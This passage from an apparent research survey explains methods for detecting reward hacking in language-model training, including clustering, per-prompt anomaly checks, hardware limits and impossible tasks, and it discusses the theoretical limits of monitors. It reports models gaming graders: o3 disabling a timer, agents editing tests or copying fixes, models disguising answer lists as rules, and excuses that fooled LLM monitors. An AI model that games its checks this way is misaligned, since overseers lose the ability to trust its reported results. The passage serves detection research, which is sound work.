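4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.
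5. Have a strong language model label the 16 outputs closest to each centre, and treat the cluster with the larger share of honest outputs as the honest one.

The score for a new output depends on its distances to the two centres.

For mathematics and programming, the researchers got the true labels from a test that the detector never saw, in which they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. They counted the policy's answer as honest if it still solved the problem and as an exploit if it failed. This is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion because it shows directly whether the policy depended on the hint. For the logic problems, they used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

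Wang and colleagues compared the fingerprints with two other detectors. One was a language model that read each output and its reasoning. The other, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at several points and checks how early the policy can give the rewarded answer. On the logic and programming tasks, the fingerprints had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.8, and TRACE had about 0.6. The language model scored about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on programming.

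On the mathematics task, the researchers also clustered ordinary text embeddings and the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while processing the text. The table shows F1 scores at four training steps.

| What the clusters use | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient fingerprints | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Hidden states | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
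| Text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The fingerprints clearly did better than the text embeddings until step 15. Length would have been of little use, since exploiting answers averaged 299 words at step 5 and honest ones 288, and by step 10 the honest ones were longer.

All three methods failed at step 20, when 92% of the answers were exploits. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it split the exploits between the two clusters instead of isolating the few honest answers. Clustering is therefore most useful while an exploit is spreading, and may miss one that already appears in most answers.

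The scores at step 20 also suggest that the researchers counted honest answers, not exploits, as the class to be found. With 92% exploits, flagging a random half of the answers would give an F1 of about 0.65 for exploits but only 0.14 for honest answers, and the reported scores are close to 0.14. The choice of class matters because F1 depends on how common the class is. In the samples whose lengths the researchers compared, 261 of 370 mathematics answers at step 5 were honest. If the detection test had the same mix, labeling every answer honest would have given an F1 of 0.83, higher than the fingerprints' score. The comparison between the methods may still hold, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mix, would have been easier to interpret.

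The results also depended on the clustering method and the number of clusters. At step 10 on mathematics, K-means scored 0.75 with two clusters, 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four. HDBSCAN, which is related to the algorithm in the Cluster Separation Index, scored 0.57. On the logic problems, the outputs formed roughly two groups at step 10 but three at step 25, and the F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.77. An engineer who doesn't know which exploits to expect has no sure way to choose the number of clusters.

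This check needs the parameters of the model that produced the outputs, either during training or from a saved checkpoint, while the other checks need only logged text and scores. Wang and colleagues report that it takes an average of 2.8 minutes per output, even with the shortcuts. At that rate, processing all 512 rollouts in a step one after another would take about a day, so the method suits small samples at occasional checkpoints.

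### Why a cluster isn't proof of an exploit

Honest outputs can also form clusters, because a cluster groups outputs that are similar in the chosen representation. A policy that learns to state its assumptions, solve the problem and then check the result will produce a compact group of high-scoring answers. Refusals are harder to separate because the same polite refusal is right for a dangerous request and wrong for a harmless one. An embedding of the answer without the prompt would place the good and bad refusals together.

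Exploits also don't have to form a single cluster. In Countdown-Code, one model rewrote the test file and a smaller one changed the target number. If a policy used both methods, its exploits could easily fall into two groups. The 26 types of exploit in EleutherAI's coding problems could form many small groups or none. Outputs may also group by topic, with an invented citation on medicine lying closer to a real one on medicine than to an invented one on law.

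Even a correctly labelled cluster can contain both honest and exploiting outputs. In the programming experiments with gradient fingerprints, the labelling model classified 94% to 100% of the central examples in the "honest" cluster as honest, but the test with wrong hints showed that only 55% to 59% of the cluster's outputs were honest. The gap may be partly because the labelling model was given only the most typical examples. In the other cluster, about 90% of the outputs were exploits. Flagging that cluster would produce few false alarms, but treating the rest as safe would miss many exploits.

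The labels still pointed in the right direction at every step the researchers tested, which suggests a practical use for clusters. A reviewer can read a few outputs from each cluster instead of hundreds at random, then check some of them with a second evaluator or a changed prompt. The sample should include outputs from the edges of each cluster as well as the centre, because central outputs alone can make a mixed cluster look uniform.

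## What can an unusual score on a single prompt show?

An exploit that works on only a handful of prompts may be too rare to form a visible cluster, and it barely moves the average reward. Suppose a training set has 5,000 prompts, and an exploit lets the policy always pass ten that it used to fail. The average reward over the whole set rises by 0.002. At 32 prompts per step, one of the ten comes up about every 16 steps, and its effect on the batch mean is too small to notice. Sorting the log by prompt makes the change obvious, because the scores on those ten prompts have gone from 0 to 1.

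### Comparing a prompt with its own history

Suppose the policy used to pass a prompt 2% of the time and now passes it in 6 of 8 rollouts. At the old rate, the chance of exactly six passes would be

28 × 0.02⁶ × 0.98² ≈ 0.0000000017

or about 2 in a billion. The 28 is the number of ways to choose which six of the eight rollouts pass. The policy has clearly changed on this prompt.

But the old rate is only an estimate. With 5,000 prompts, each one comes up about once every 156 steps, and the 2% might represent a single pass in 48 rollouts from six earlier visits. Fisher's exact test accounts for this by computing the chance that, if the seven passes were spread at random among all 56 rollouts, at least six would fall in the latest eight. That chance is about 6 in a million, which is much higher than 2 in a billion but still small enough to stand out even among 5,000 prompts.

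For graded scores, an engineer can measure how many standard deviations a score is from the prompt's average. GRPO's advantage measures this too, but it can't exceed about 2.65 in a group of eight, so it hides how extreme a score is. Using the mean and standard deviation of the other seven scores works better. If those are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, an eighth score of 5 is about 26 standard deviations above their mean, and a score of 50 is about 290. Scores from earlier visits to the prompt are an even better reference, because they can also reveal an exploit that all eight current answers use.

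As with a jump in the average reward, these calculations show that the policy changed, but not whether it learned the task or an exploit. Learning the task can be just as abrupt. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model passed all of a problem's tests in fewer than 1% of rollouts for about 450 steps. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites that work as an example of a general pattern in which a policy earns almost no reward for a long time and then rises quickly to near-perfect accuracy. The policy improves quickly once it can pass with some regularity, but until then it learns mostly from lucky guesses, which carry little information.

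### Comparing it with similar prompts

If the policy has learned a real skill, other prompts that need the skill should improve too. Suppose the pass rate on similar prompts has risen from 2% to 60%. Six or more passes in eight rollouts would then happen about 32% of the time, so the example prompt's score would not be unusual. If the pass rate on similar prompts is still near 2%, the score deserves a closer look.

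*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* presents a theory in which a policy masters short problems before longer ones of the same kind. If a policy suddenly passes a long problem while failing the shorter ones, it may have found a way to pass without solving it.

Grouping prompts by how the evaluator scores them, as well as by subject, helps distinguish new skills from exploits. A new skill should spread across prompts that require it, whatever tests they use, whereas an exploit should spread across prompts with the same flaw in their tests or files, even if the prompts are otherwise unrelated. Luo, Luu and colleagues found this concentration when they audited 3,810 passing attempts by AI agents at the company Scale AI (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026). A few flaws accounted for most of the confirmed exploits, especially project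 histories that let agents look up the reference solution. Their LLM judges confirmed exploits by GPT-5.6 Sol on 68% of the tasks they compared in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs, but on 13% in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

A newer model's failure on a prompt can also reveal that an older model passed it through an exploit. On SWE-bench Pro, the auditors compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1, on 49 tasks that Fable 5 had passed. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of them, and Fable 5 had exploited 12 of those 13.

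But this comparison only works if the successor cannot solve the task honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 71 of 104 tasks, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed 96 without a confirmed exploit. On at least 63 tasks, the exploit disappeared but the score stayed the same, so comparing pass/fail results would not have revealed it. Luo and colleagues did not give all the models identical access to project histories and the internet, so these differences may not come from the models alone.

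### Scores beyond a physical limit

Some tasks have a known limit on honest scores, and then a check needs no history at all. Programs for graphics processors are a good example because the evaluator scores their running time, and the hardware sets a minimum. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 such tasks from the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimate it as

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

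The formula takes the larger of the two times because a processor can calculate and move data simultaneously. One task requires moving about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the processor's peak of 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the minimum. If a program reports a shorter time, Lin and colleagues inspect it for exploits and check their own estimate for errors. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) flags only times more than 10% below the minimum, to allow for measurement noise. On this task, it would flag times under 0.054 milliseconds.

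Looking for unusual scores on a single prompt works well for catching exploits that skip the work a task requires. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes programs that could compute a result once and return the stored copy in every later iteration. These programs passed the correctness checks and showed implausibly large speedups.

A legitimate program can occasionally beat the estimated limit, because the estimate uses the size of the data and ignores its content. If the data are very repetitive, the program may be able to skip some of the work. More often, the limit is too far below actual running times to reveal an exploit. Lin and colleagues note that a program can run ten times faster than the reference version and still take more than ten times the estimated minimum time. An exploit could then cut the program's running time by another 90% without crossing the limit. They flagged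 14.5% of an agent's submissions for reward exploitation using other checks, such as tests for tampering with the timer and an LLM judge that read the code.

The best human result is a less certain upper limit, since a model may exceed it without exploiting the scoring. It is also valid only if the people who achieved it didn't exploit the scoring themselves.

### METR's search for suspiciously high scores

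METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out technical work on their own, describes a search based on high scores in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). The models were finished, so the scores were not used to train them, but the same check can be applied to training rollouts. METR's human testers provided a fairly clean comparison because they had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one case in which a person had exploited the scoring as the models did.

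METR looked for anomalously high-scoring runs by OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and had people inspect them. In one run, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the correct answer, which the evaluator had already computed. It also disabled a function that the timer needed, so it seemed to take almost no time. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes another task, where the goal is a faster training script that produces nearly the same model. A script can exploit this task by copying the finished model and skipping the training.

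High scores led METR to three families of tasks with exploits. The reviewers then read every o3 run in those families, including those with ordinary scores, and found far more attempts, many of which had failed and so had not raised the score. On one task, o3 eventually tried to exploit the scoring in every run. High scores were therefore more useful for choosing which tasks to read than for counting exploits. Failed attempts matter in training because a policy that keeps trying may eventually succeed and be rewarded.

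A high score could also be hard to interpret. One task allowed only a small set of operations, and models often scored very well by using forbidden ones that the evaluator did not detect. METR left this task out of its results because the models might have forgotten the rule. In another task, o3 wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward exploitation, although it could not have affected the score.

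The method did not work on HCAST, METR's set of software tasks. Many HCAST tasks give only a pass or a fail, and none gives a score above 1, so a successful exploit gets the same score as a good solution. METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the runs and report suspected exploits, which people then reviewed. METR found exploitation in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs, compared with the 30.4% on RE-Bench that Luo and colleagues quote.

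METR suggests that o3 exploited RE-Bench more than HCAST because it could see the entire scoring program there, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. Task difficulty or the software around the model could also have contributed. The search methods may also explain part of the gap, since people read every run in the worst RE-Bench families but only the flagged runs on HCAST.

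METR compared the high-score check with the LLM monitor on RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). It used the score check without reading the rest of each family. Both methods found the same two real exploits. The monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more.

Of the five known exploits, the score check found three and the monitor found four. If the two methods missed exploits independently, these counts would suggest about six exploits in total. That estimate rests on very few cases, and it would be too low if both methods tend to miss the same subtle exploits. METR concluded that its overall figures might be significant underestimates. Both methods also had a very high false-alarm rate, so METR used them only to narrow down the runs for people to review. Review could still be difficult when a model did not describe its strategy, because telling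 a clever optimisation from an exploit sometimes required knowing the task and reading the code carefully.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

A pass/fail score can still reveal an exploit on a task that an honest attempt is certain to fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of problems that require repairs to real software projects.

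Two kinds of change put the tests in conflict with the written description. The first replaces one expected answer with a wrong one. For example, a function that should return 2 for a certain input now has to return 3. The second keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. The strictest instructions tell the model to follow the written description, stop if a test is flawed, and leave the tests alone. A model can then pass only by breaking the instructions, for instance by editing a test or writing special code for the altered input.

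An LLM altered the tests, and some of its changes did not work. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original solution and on the unrepaired project, and dropped a task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks whose tests expected a wrong answer and 3.4% of those whose tests contradicted each other. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench, which had no standard solutions. The table shows how often GPT-5 passed.

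| Altered tasks | Instructions | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one wrong answer | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict, with an option to call for a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one wrong answer | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Strict | 1% |
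| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Looser | 92% |

A single pass is informative here because the normal rate is zero. LLM monitors that read the passing SWE-bench attempts identified only 42% to 65% of them as exploits. They missed some because the attempt included a plausible excuse, such as the need to support older software versions. But a pass doesn't always prove bad intent. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate fell to almost zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from models trying to make their programs handle unexpected cases.

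The pass rates also depend heavily on wording, so they are comparable only under the same instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them to write code just to satisfy that test. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so anyway. In teams whose instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% did so in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. When Vaid added that sentence to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 exploited the test, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

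Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a teammate's exploit that the system had accepted. If those cases were independent, the result is still compatible with a true exploitation rate of up to about 3.5%.

Engineers can also use impossible tasks to track what a policy learns during training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable scoring and tested it on separate impossible tasks. The model's pass rate rose from 3% to 38% on the LiveCodeBench version of the impossible tasks, but only slightly on the SWE-bench version. An engineer using only the SWE-bench tasks would have seen much less of the change. The training software should exclude impossible tasks from the policy's updates, because rewarding a pass would teach the exploit.

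A low pass rate on impossible tasks is weak evidence against exploits that would not help with such tasks. Many agents in the audit by Luo and colleagues copied the reference solution from a project's history. An agent that did this would fail the altered SWE-bench tests, because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that the original solution fails.

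## Which exploits do the checks catch, and which look normal?

Training statistics work best on exploits that change something easy to measure, such as answer length or program running time. The table shows which of nine kinds of exploit each of the five families of checks would catch. "Yes" means the check would probably raise an alarm around the time the exploit begins. "Partly" means it would do so only late, briefly or for some versions of the exploit, and "no" means the exploit would look like ordinary training. Entries marked with an asterisk are based on reasoning about how the check works. Each of the others is based on an experiment that measured the statistic or the behaviour behind it.

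| Exploit | Reward over time | Score distribution | Length and formatting | Embeddings | Single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | No* | No* | Yes | Partly | No* |
| Stock phrases | Yes | Partly* | Partly | No* | Partly* |
| Self-praise | Yes | Partly* | Partly* | No* | Partly* |
| Repeated actions that do nothing | No | Partly | Yes* | Yes* | No* |
| Impossible scores | No* | Yes* | No* | No* | Yes |
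| Code that passes incomplete tests | No | No* | No* | No* | No |
| Listing answers instead of inferring a rule | No* | No* | Partly* | Partly* | Partly* |
| Agreeing with the user | No* | No* | Partly | No* | No* |
| Persuasive but wrong answers | No* | No* | No | No* | No* |

Padding shows up in length counts on very different tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes models that learned to build web pages. The policy wrote longer and longer code to raise its score when the judge saw only source code and still screenshots, but code length stayed stable when the judge tried out the finished page in a browser. Embeddings caught severe repetition in the InfoRM experiments, but a policy can also pad its answers with varied text.

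In CHERRL, planted phrases and self-praise spread fast enough to visibly raise the average reward. Counting words would also find them, but only if you knew which words to count. OpenAI had difficulty with this in the goblin case. A fixed bonus can briefly create a second peak in the scores, and the first outputs to earn the bonus stand out from other answers to the same prompt. Both signs fade once most outputs do.

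In the slide-generation run, neither the average reward nor the range of rewards revealed the exploit in time. Because the outputs consisted mostly of one repeated call, either counting the calls to each tool or comparing embeddings would have exposed it. Impossible scores need a check on each result, since a single running time below the hardware's minimum justifies an alarm even if the average reward and the program's text look normal.

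### What the missed exploits have in common

The last four rows contain no "yes". The checks miss some exploits, such as the format bias in CHERRL, because those exploits grow slowly and a check for sudden change only detects changes faster than normal learning.

Other exploits earn a score that honest work could also earn. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier checks the rule against the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some models disguised the list as a rule, for example by writing that a train goes east if it has one of several cars identified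 by number. Both kinds of list receive full marks, as a real rule does.

To tell real rules from lists of answers, the researchers renamed every train and car, kept the colours and other properties, and tested the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced none of these list shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the 20 difficulty levels. A single-prompt check might catch a policy that passes hard puzzles and fails easy ones. But if the policy solves the easy puzzles with real rules and lists answers only for the hard ones, its scores look like those of a policy that solves them all with real rules.

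Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model. The verifier for the first copy checked answers on the original puzzles, and midway through training a gap opened between that copy's rewards on the original and renamed puzzles and kept widening. The verifier for the second copy used the renamed puzzles, and the gap stayed near zero. An ordinary log would contain only one of the two rewards, so it would not show the gap. These results come from a single kind of puzzle, and other reasoning tasks may not allow such a clean test.

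Exploits can also have an ordinary length and style. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes two ways a policy can agree with the user. The policy may insert phrases such as "you're right that", which a program can count. It may also argue for the user's view and leave out the evidence against it, which can read like any other competent answer. The evaluator stress test missed most answers that merely agreed with the user and most confident falsehoods.

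The survey adds that a flattering tone hardly affects the KL divergence. If the share of answers that open with a compliment rises from 5% to 35% and nothing else changes, the KL divergence of a whole answer rises by about 0.43, or less than 0.001 per token in a 500-token answer. Any harmless change in wording could add as much.

A reference distribution offers no protection against errors it already contains. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short Python problems from a collection called MBPP. One set of runs based the reward on the original tests, about three per problem, and a parallel set used about 105 newer tests per problem. When the original tests determined the reward, some programs earned it despite failing the newer tests.

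In the main model, the share of such programs among all passes averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang elsewhere puts the overall share at 8.8%, so the level is less certain than the trend. The share was also flat in one of two other models and fell slightly in the other. These programs appeared on the same problems early and late in training. Neither the average reward nor a comparison of each prompt with its own history would have revealed them.

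Zhang then examined all 2,821 such programs from the main model. About 48% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the newer tests or time limits. For the most persistent error, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another, and none showed signs of deliberate exploitation such as hard-coded answers. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and training did not make the errors more common. So the verifier accepted many errors, but strictly speaking the policy did not learn to exploit them.

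The harm was also small. Training with the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward than training with the newer ones, but the resulting models did only 0.2 points worse on unseen problems, and Zhang's analysis puts the upper limit on that harm at 0.75 points. The logged reward therefore overstated how good the policy was. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps. An extension to 800 steps showed no increase in harm, but larger models may behave differently.

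### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain mathematically when accepted errors do grow. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning training with a verifier.) They divide a policy's outputs into correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output. If p is the share of outputs that pass and q is the accepted errors' share of those passes, then

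share of correct outputs = p × (1 − q)

The average reward equals p, so a training log contains p but not q. The table shows two possible outcomes of the same training run.

| | Passes (p) | Accepted errors' share of passes (q) | Correct outputs | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 20% | 48% | 12% |
| Later, outcome A | 80% | 30% | 56% | 24% |
| Later, outcome B | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

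The reward rises by 20 points in both outcomes. The share of passes that are accepted errors also rises, by 10 points in outcome A and 30 in outcome B. The policy still gets better at the task in outcome A, because the extra passes make up for the larger share of errors, but it gets worse in outcome B.

At any moment, correctness falls if

p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

For example, suppose one update at the start raises p by 0.01 and q by 0.02. The extra passes add 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to correctness, and the shift towards errors removes 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. The share of correct outputs falls by about 0.004 while the reward rises.

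Whether accepted errors (wrong outputs that the verifier accepts) grow faster than correct outputs depends partly on how common each already is. In the simplest case, with one prompt and one possible output of each kind, the accepted error gains on the correct output only if the policy already produces the error more often. The verifier rewards both equally, so the more common output receives more reinforcement. Real models are less predictable because all their outputs depend on the same parameters, so learning to give correct answers can make similar wrong answers more or less likely.

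A policy's correctness can improve for a while and then decline under the same verifier. Moya and colleagues illustrated this with a much simpler learner than a language model. When wrong answers made up 10% of those the verifier passed at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

They also trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. The task made the exploit unusually easy, but the result shows that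 a model's pass rate can be far higher than its accuracy.

*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar divergence in coding agents, models that work on software projects by running commands and editing files. The tasks came from real changes to GitHub projects, and an agent passed if its repaired project passed the tests. Agents could cheat by finding the original fix online or by changing the tests. The Qwen Team used a monitor to search the full log of each attempt for such behaviour, and called a pass "clean" if the monitor found none.

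The table compares an ordinary run with one that penalised attempts the monitor flagged. Each total pass rate is the sum of the clean and flagged pass rates.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training: all passes | Ordinary training: clean passes | With penalty: all passes | With penalty: clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
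| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

Ordinary training produced the better model on all three benchmarks when judged by pass rate, but a much worse one when judged by clean passes. During the ordinary run, the pass rate stayed high while the rate of clean passes fell sharply late in training, so someone watching only a chart of the reward would have seen no reason to stop.

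The scores of individual attempts were not much more informative. In a review of attempts on the training tasks, 60.0% passed. Attempts in which the agent retrieved the solution passed more often, at 72.3%, but they made up only 4.3% of the total. Agents that tampered with the tests passed 47.3% of the time, and those that tampered with the evaluation software passed 41.5% of the time. An engineer who read only the highest-scoring attempts would therefore have seen less of these two kinds of tampering than one who read a random sample.

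The clean rate doesn't measure correctness, because an attempt without suspicious behaviour can still pass by satisfying incomplete tests. An agent that looked up a fix might also have solved the problem without it, so counting every flagged pass as a failure may exaggerate the decline. The penalty trains the policy to avoid whatever the monitor detects, which can reduce flags without removing every exploit. The Qwen Team tried to limit this by reviewing new attempts throughout training and adding the exploits they found to the monitor's list.

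### Why the training record can't settle the question

A log that records only the pass rate is the same in outcomes A and B of the earlier example. Moya and colleagues asked whether a more complete log would distinguish such cases. They considered one that contains every prompt, output and verifier score, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It lacks only information about correctness beyond the verifier's scores.

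Their Proposition 4.1 states that this record has the same probability distribution whether all accepted outputs are correct or some are errors, so no monitor that uses only the record can tell the two situations apart.

The proof compares two imaginary worlds where training begins with the same model, verifier, prompts and random numbers. In one world, every output that the verifier accepts is correct. In the other, some of those same outputs are wrong. At the first step, the policy gets the same prompt in both worlds and writes the same output. The verifier returns the same score, because it applies the same test and has no information about whether the output is correct. The update is therefore the same, so both worlds still have the same policy and the same record. By the same reasoning, every later step is also identical.

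If a world with errors and a world without them produce identical records, a deterministic monitor makes the same decision in both, so it either raises a false alarm in the world without errors or misses the errors in the other. A monitor that makes some of its choices at random has the same probability of raising an alarm in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate and its AUROC for this comparison is 50%, which is chance. Longer training doesn't help, because it only adds identical entries to both records.

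An engineer may know that some accepted outputs are wrong and want to find out which. According to Proposition 4.2, for any monitor and any accepted output, there is a possible set of correct labels under which the monitor misjudges that output at least half the time.

The proof again uses two worlds, but now both contain accepted errors. Every accepted output that is correct in the first world is wrong in the second, and vice versa. The records are again identical, so a monitor that calls a certain output correct with a probability of 70% in one world does the same in the other. It is wrong 30% of the time in the world where the output is correct and 70% of the time in the world where it isn't. Whatever the monitor's probability, these two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

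### How far the result reaches

These worst-case results rule out a monitor that works in every world consistent with the verifier, but many of those worlds are absurd. In one such world for Countdown-Code, rewriting the test file is the right way to solve an arithmetic puzzle and an honest expression is a mistake. Anyone who understands the puzzle can dismiss that world and then easily find the exploits by searching for changes to the test file, although the verifier's scores are no more informative than before. Moya and colleagues point out that knowledge of a task can exclude the worlds their proofs depend on.

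The checks in the table all rely on such outside knowledge, often implicitly. The minimum running time comes from the hardware's specifications. A length check assumes that the extra words are probably not worth the extra score, which is reasonable for chat but was wrong for R1-Zero's reasoning. Comparing outputs with those of the starting model assumes that the starting model's passes were mostly legitimate, but they often weren't on the most affected of Zhang's Python problems. Helff and colleagues' renaming test assumes that a real rule doesn't depend on the trains' names, which follows from the task.

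A check can therefore work well if its assumption fits the exploit. The proofs show that better logging can't replace that assumption. The result also doesn't apply to an LLM judge that reads the outputs, since the judge has knowledge from its own training, but it may miss the same things the verifier misses.

The result also assumes a verifier that gives only a pass or a fail and doesn't change during training. If developers add tests partway through, some outputs that used to pass will fail, and the disagreement between the old and new verdicts is new evidence about correctness. Real verifiers also reject some correct outputs, but allowing for this doesn't make detection easier, because it only adds to the possible worlds. The two-world argument applies to any training method that learns from the record alone. The predictions about when accepted errors will grow are less general, because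 they describe idealised training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise.

### What audits add

In Moya and colleagues' usage, an audit reveals whether one accepted output is really correct. The record lacks this information, and having it rules out every world in which that output has the opposite label.

Engineers can estimate how common accepted errors are by auditing a random sample of passes, although the label on one output can't establish with certainty whether another is correct. If they audit 100 randomly chosen passes and find 20 errors, errors probably make up between about 13% and 29% of all passes. If all 100 are correct, the share could still be as high as 3%. An exploit used in 1% of passes has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

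An audit before training can show which problems to watch. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each untrained model and ran them through the older and newer tests. Among programs that passed the older tests, the share that failed the newer ones on each problem had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how often training later rewarded such programs. These programs made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs during training on the 77 problems where the audit had found any, and 2.1% on the other 173. This audit needs a stronger set of tests, but only for one round of samples.

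Audits can also change what the policy learns. Moya and colleagues prove in a third proposition that no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs. The usual KL penalty is one such adjustment. It limits how far the policy moves but doesn't favour correct outputs over accepted errors.

Their alternative calculates the change to the model's parameters that would make the audited errors less likely. It then removes the part that would affect the overall pass rate and adds the rest to the ordinary update. In the digit task, 97.2% of answers were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter, compared with 2.2% for ordinary GRPO.

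These figures come from a task with one dominant way to exploit the verifier and a simple rule that gives perfect labels. The mathematical guarantee requires audits that cover every accepted error the policy produces and a correction strong enough to outweigh the reward for those errors. A policy with many rare exploits would be harder to correct, because a small sample of audits would miss some of them.

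### Wrong answers that persuade people

A human audit only helps if the auditor can recognise a wrong answer, and training may make this harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward stands in for human approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer to a question or programming problem was correct. For the questions, the researchers used both a general reward model and a task-specific one.

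| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After RLHF, the answers were barely more correct, but people approved more of them, mainly because they accepted more wrong ones. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators judged answers correctly less than half the time. Wen and colleagues concluded that RLHF had unintentionally made wrong answers more convincing.

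Later work casts doubt on much of that evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and experiments and found major bugs. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward exploitation, and may explain a significant portion of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims.

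Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object to using these experiments as evidence of how often that happens under normal training. They re-ran only one of the experiments, so the others are doubtful but not refuted. The human judgements may still show that people struggle to spot errors once a policy has exploited a badly flawed reward, but the size of the effect could be very different with a sound reward. The time limit also matters, because an auditor who can run the code or check the sources has more evidence than a reader who has ten minutes to judge a persuasive answer.

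## How accurate are the alarms, and how should thresholds be set?

A check that does well in an experiment can produce mostly false alarms in a real training run, because exploits are usually much more common in experiments. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rollouts are exploits, and a check has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 of the exploits and 495 of the 9,900 harmless rollouts, so its precision is only about 15%. If 10 of the rollouts are exploits, precision falls below 2%.

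Precision therefore changes during a run even if the check doesn't. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision is 15% when exploits make up 1% of rollouts, 89% at 30% and 95% at 50%. An alarm is least reliable when an exploit has just begun to spread, which is when a warning would be most useful.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on identifying exploits among outputs from public datasets. The table compares one of those models with two sets of detectors from earlier sections. The last column assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same when exploits are rarer.

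| Check | Exploits in the test | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
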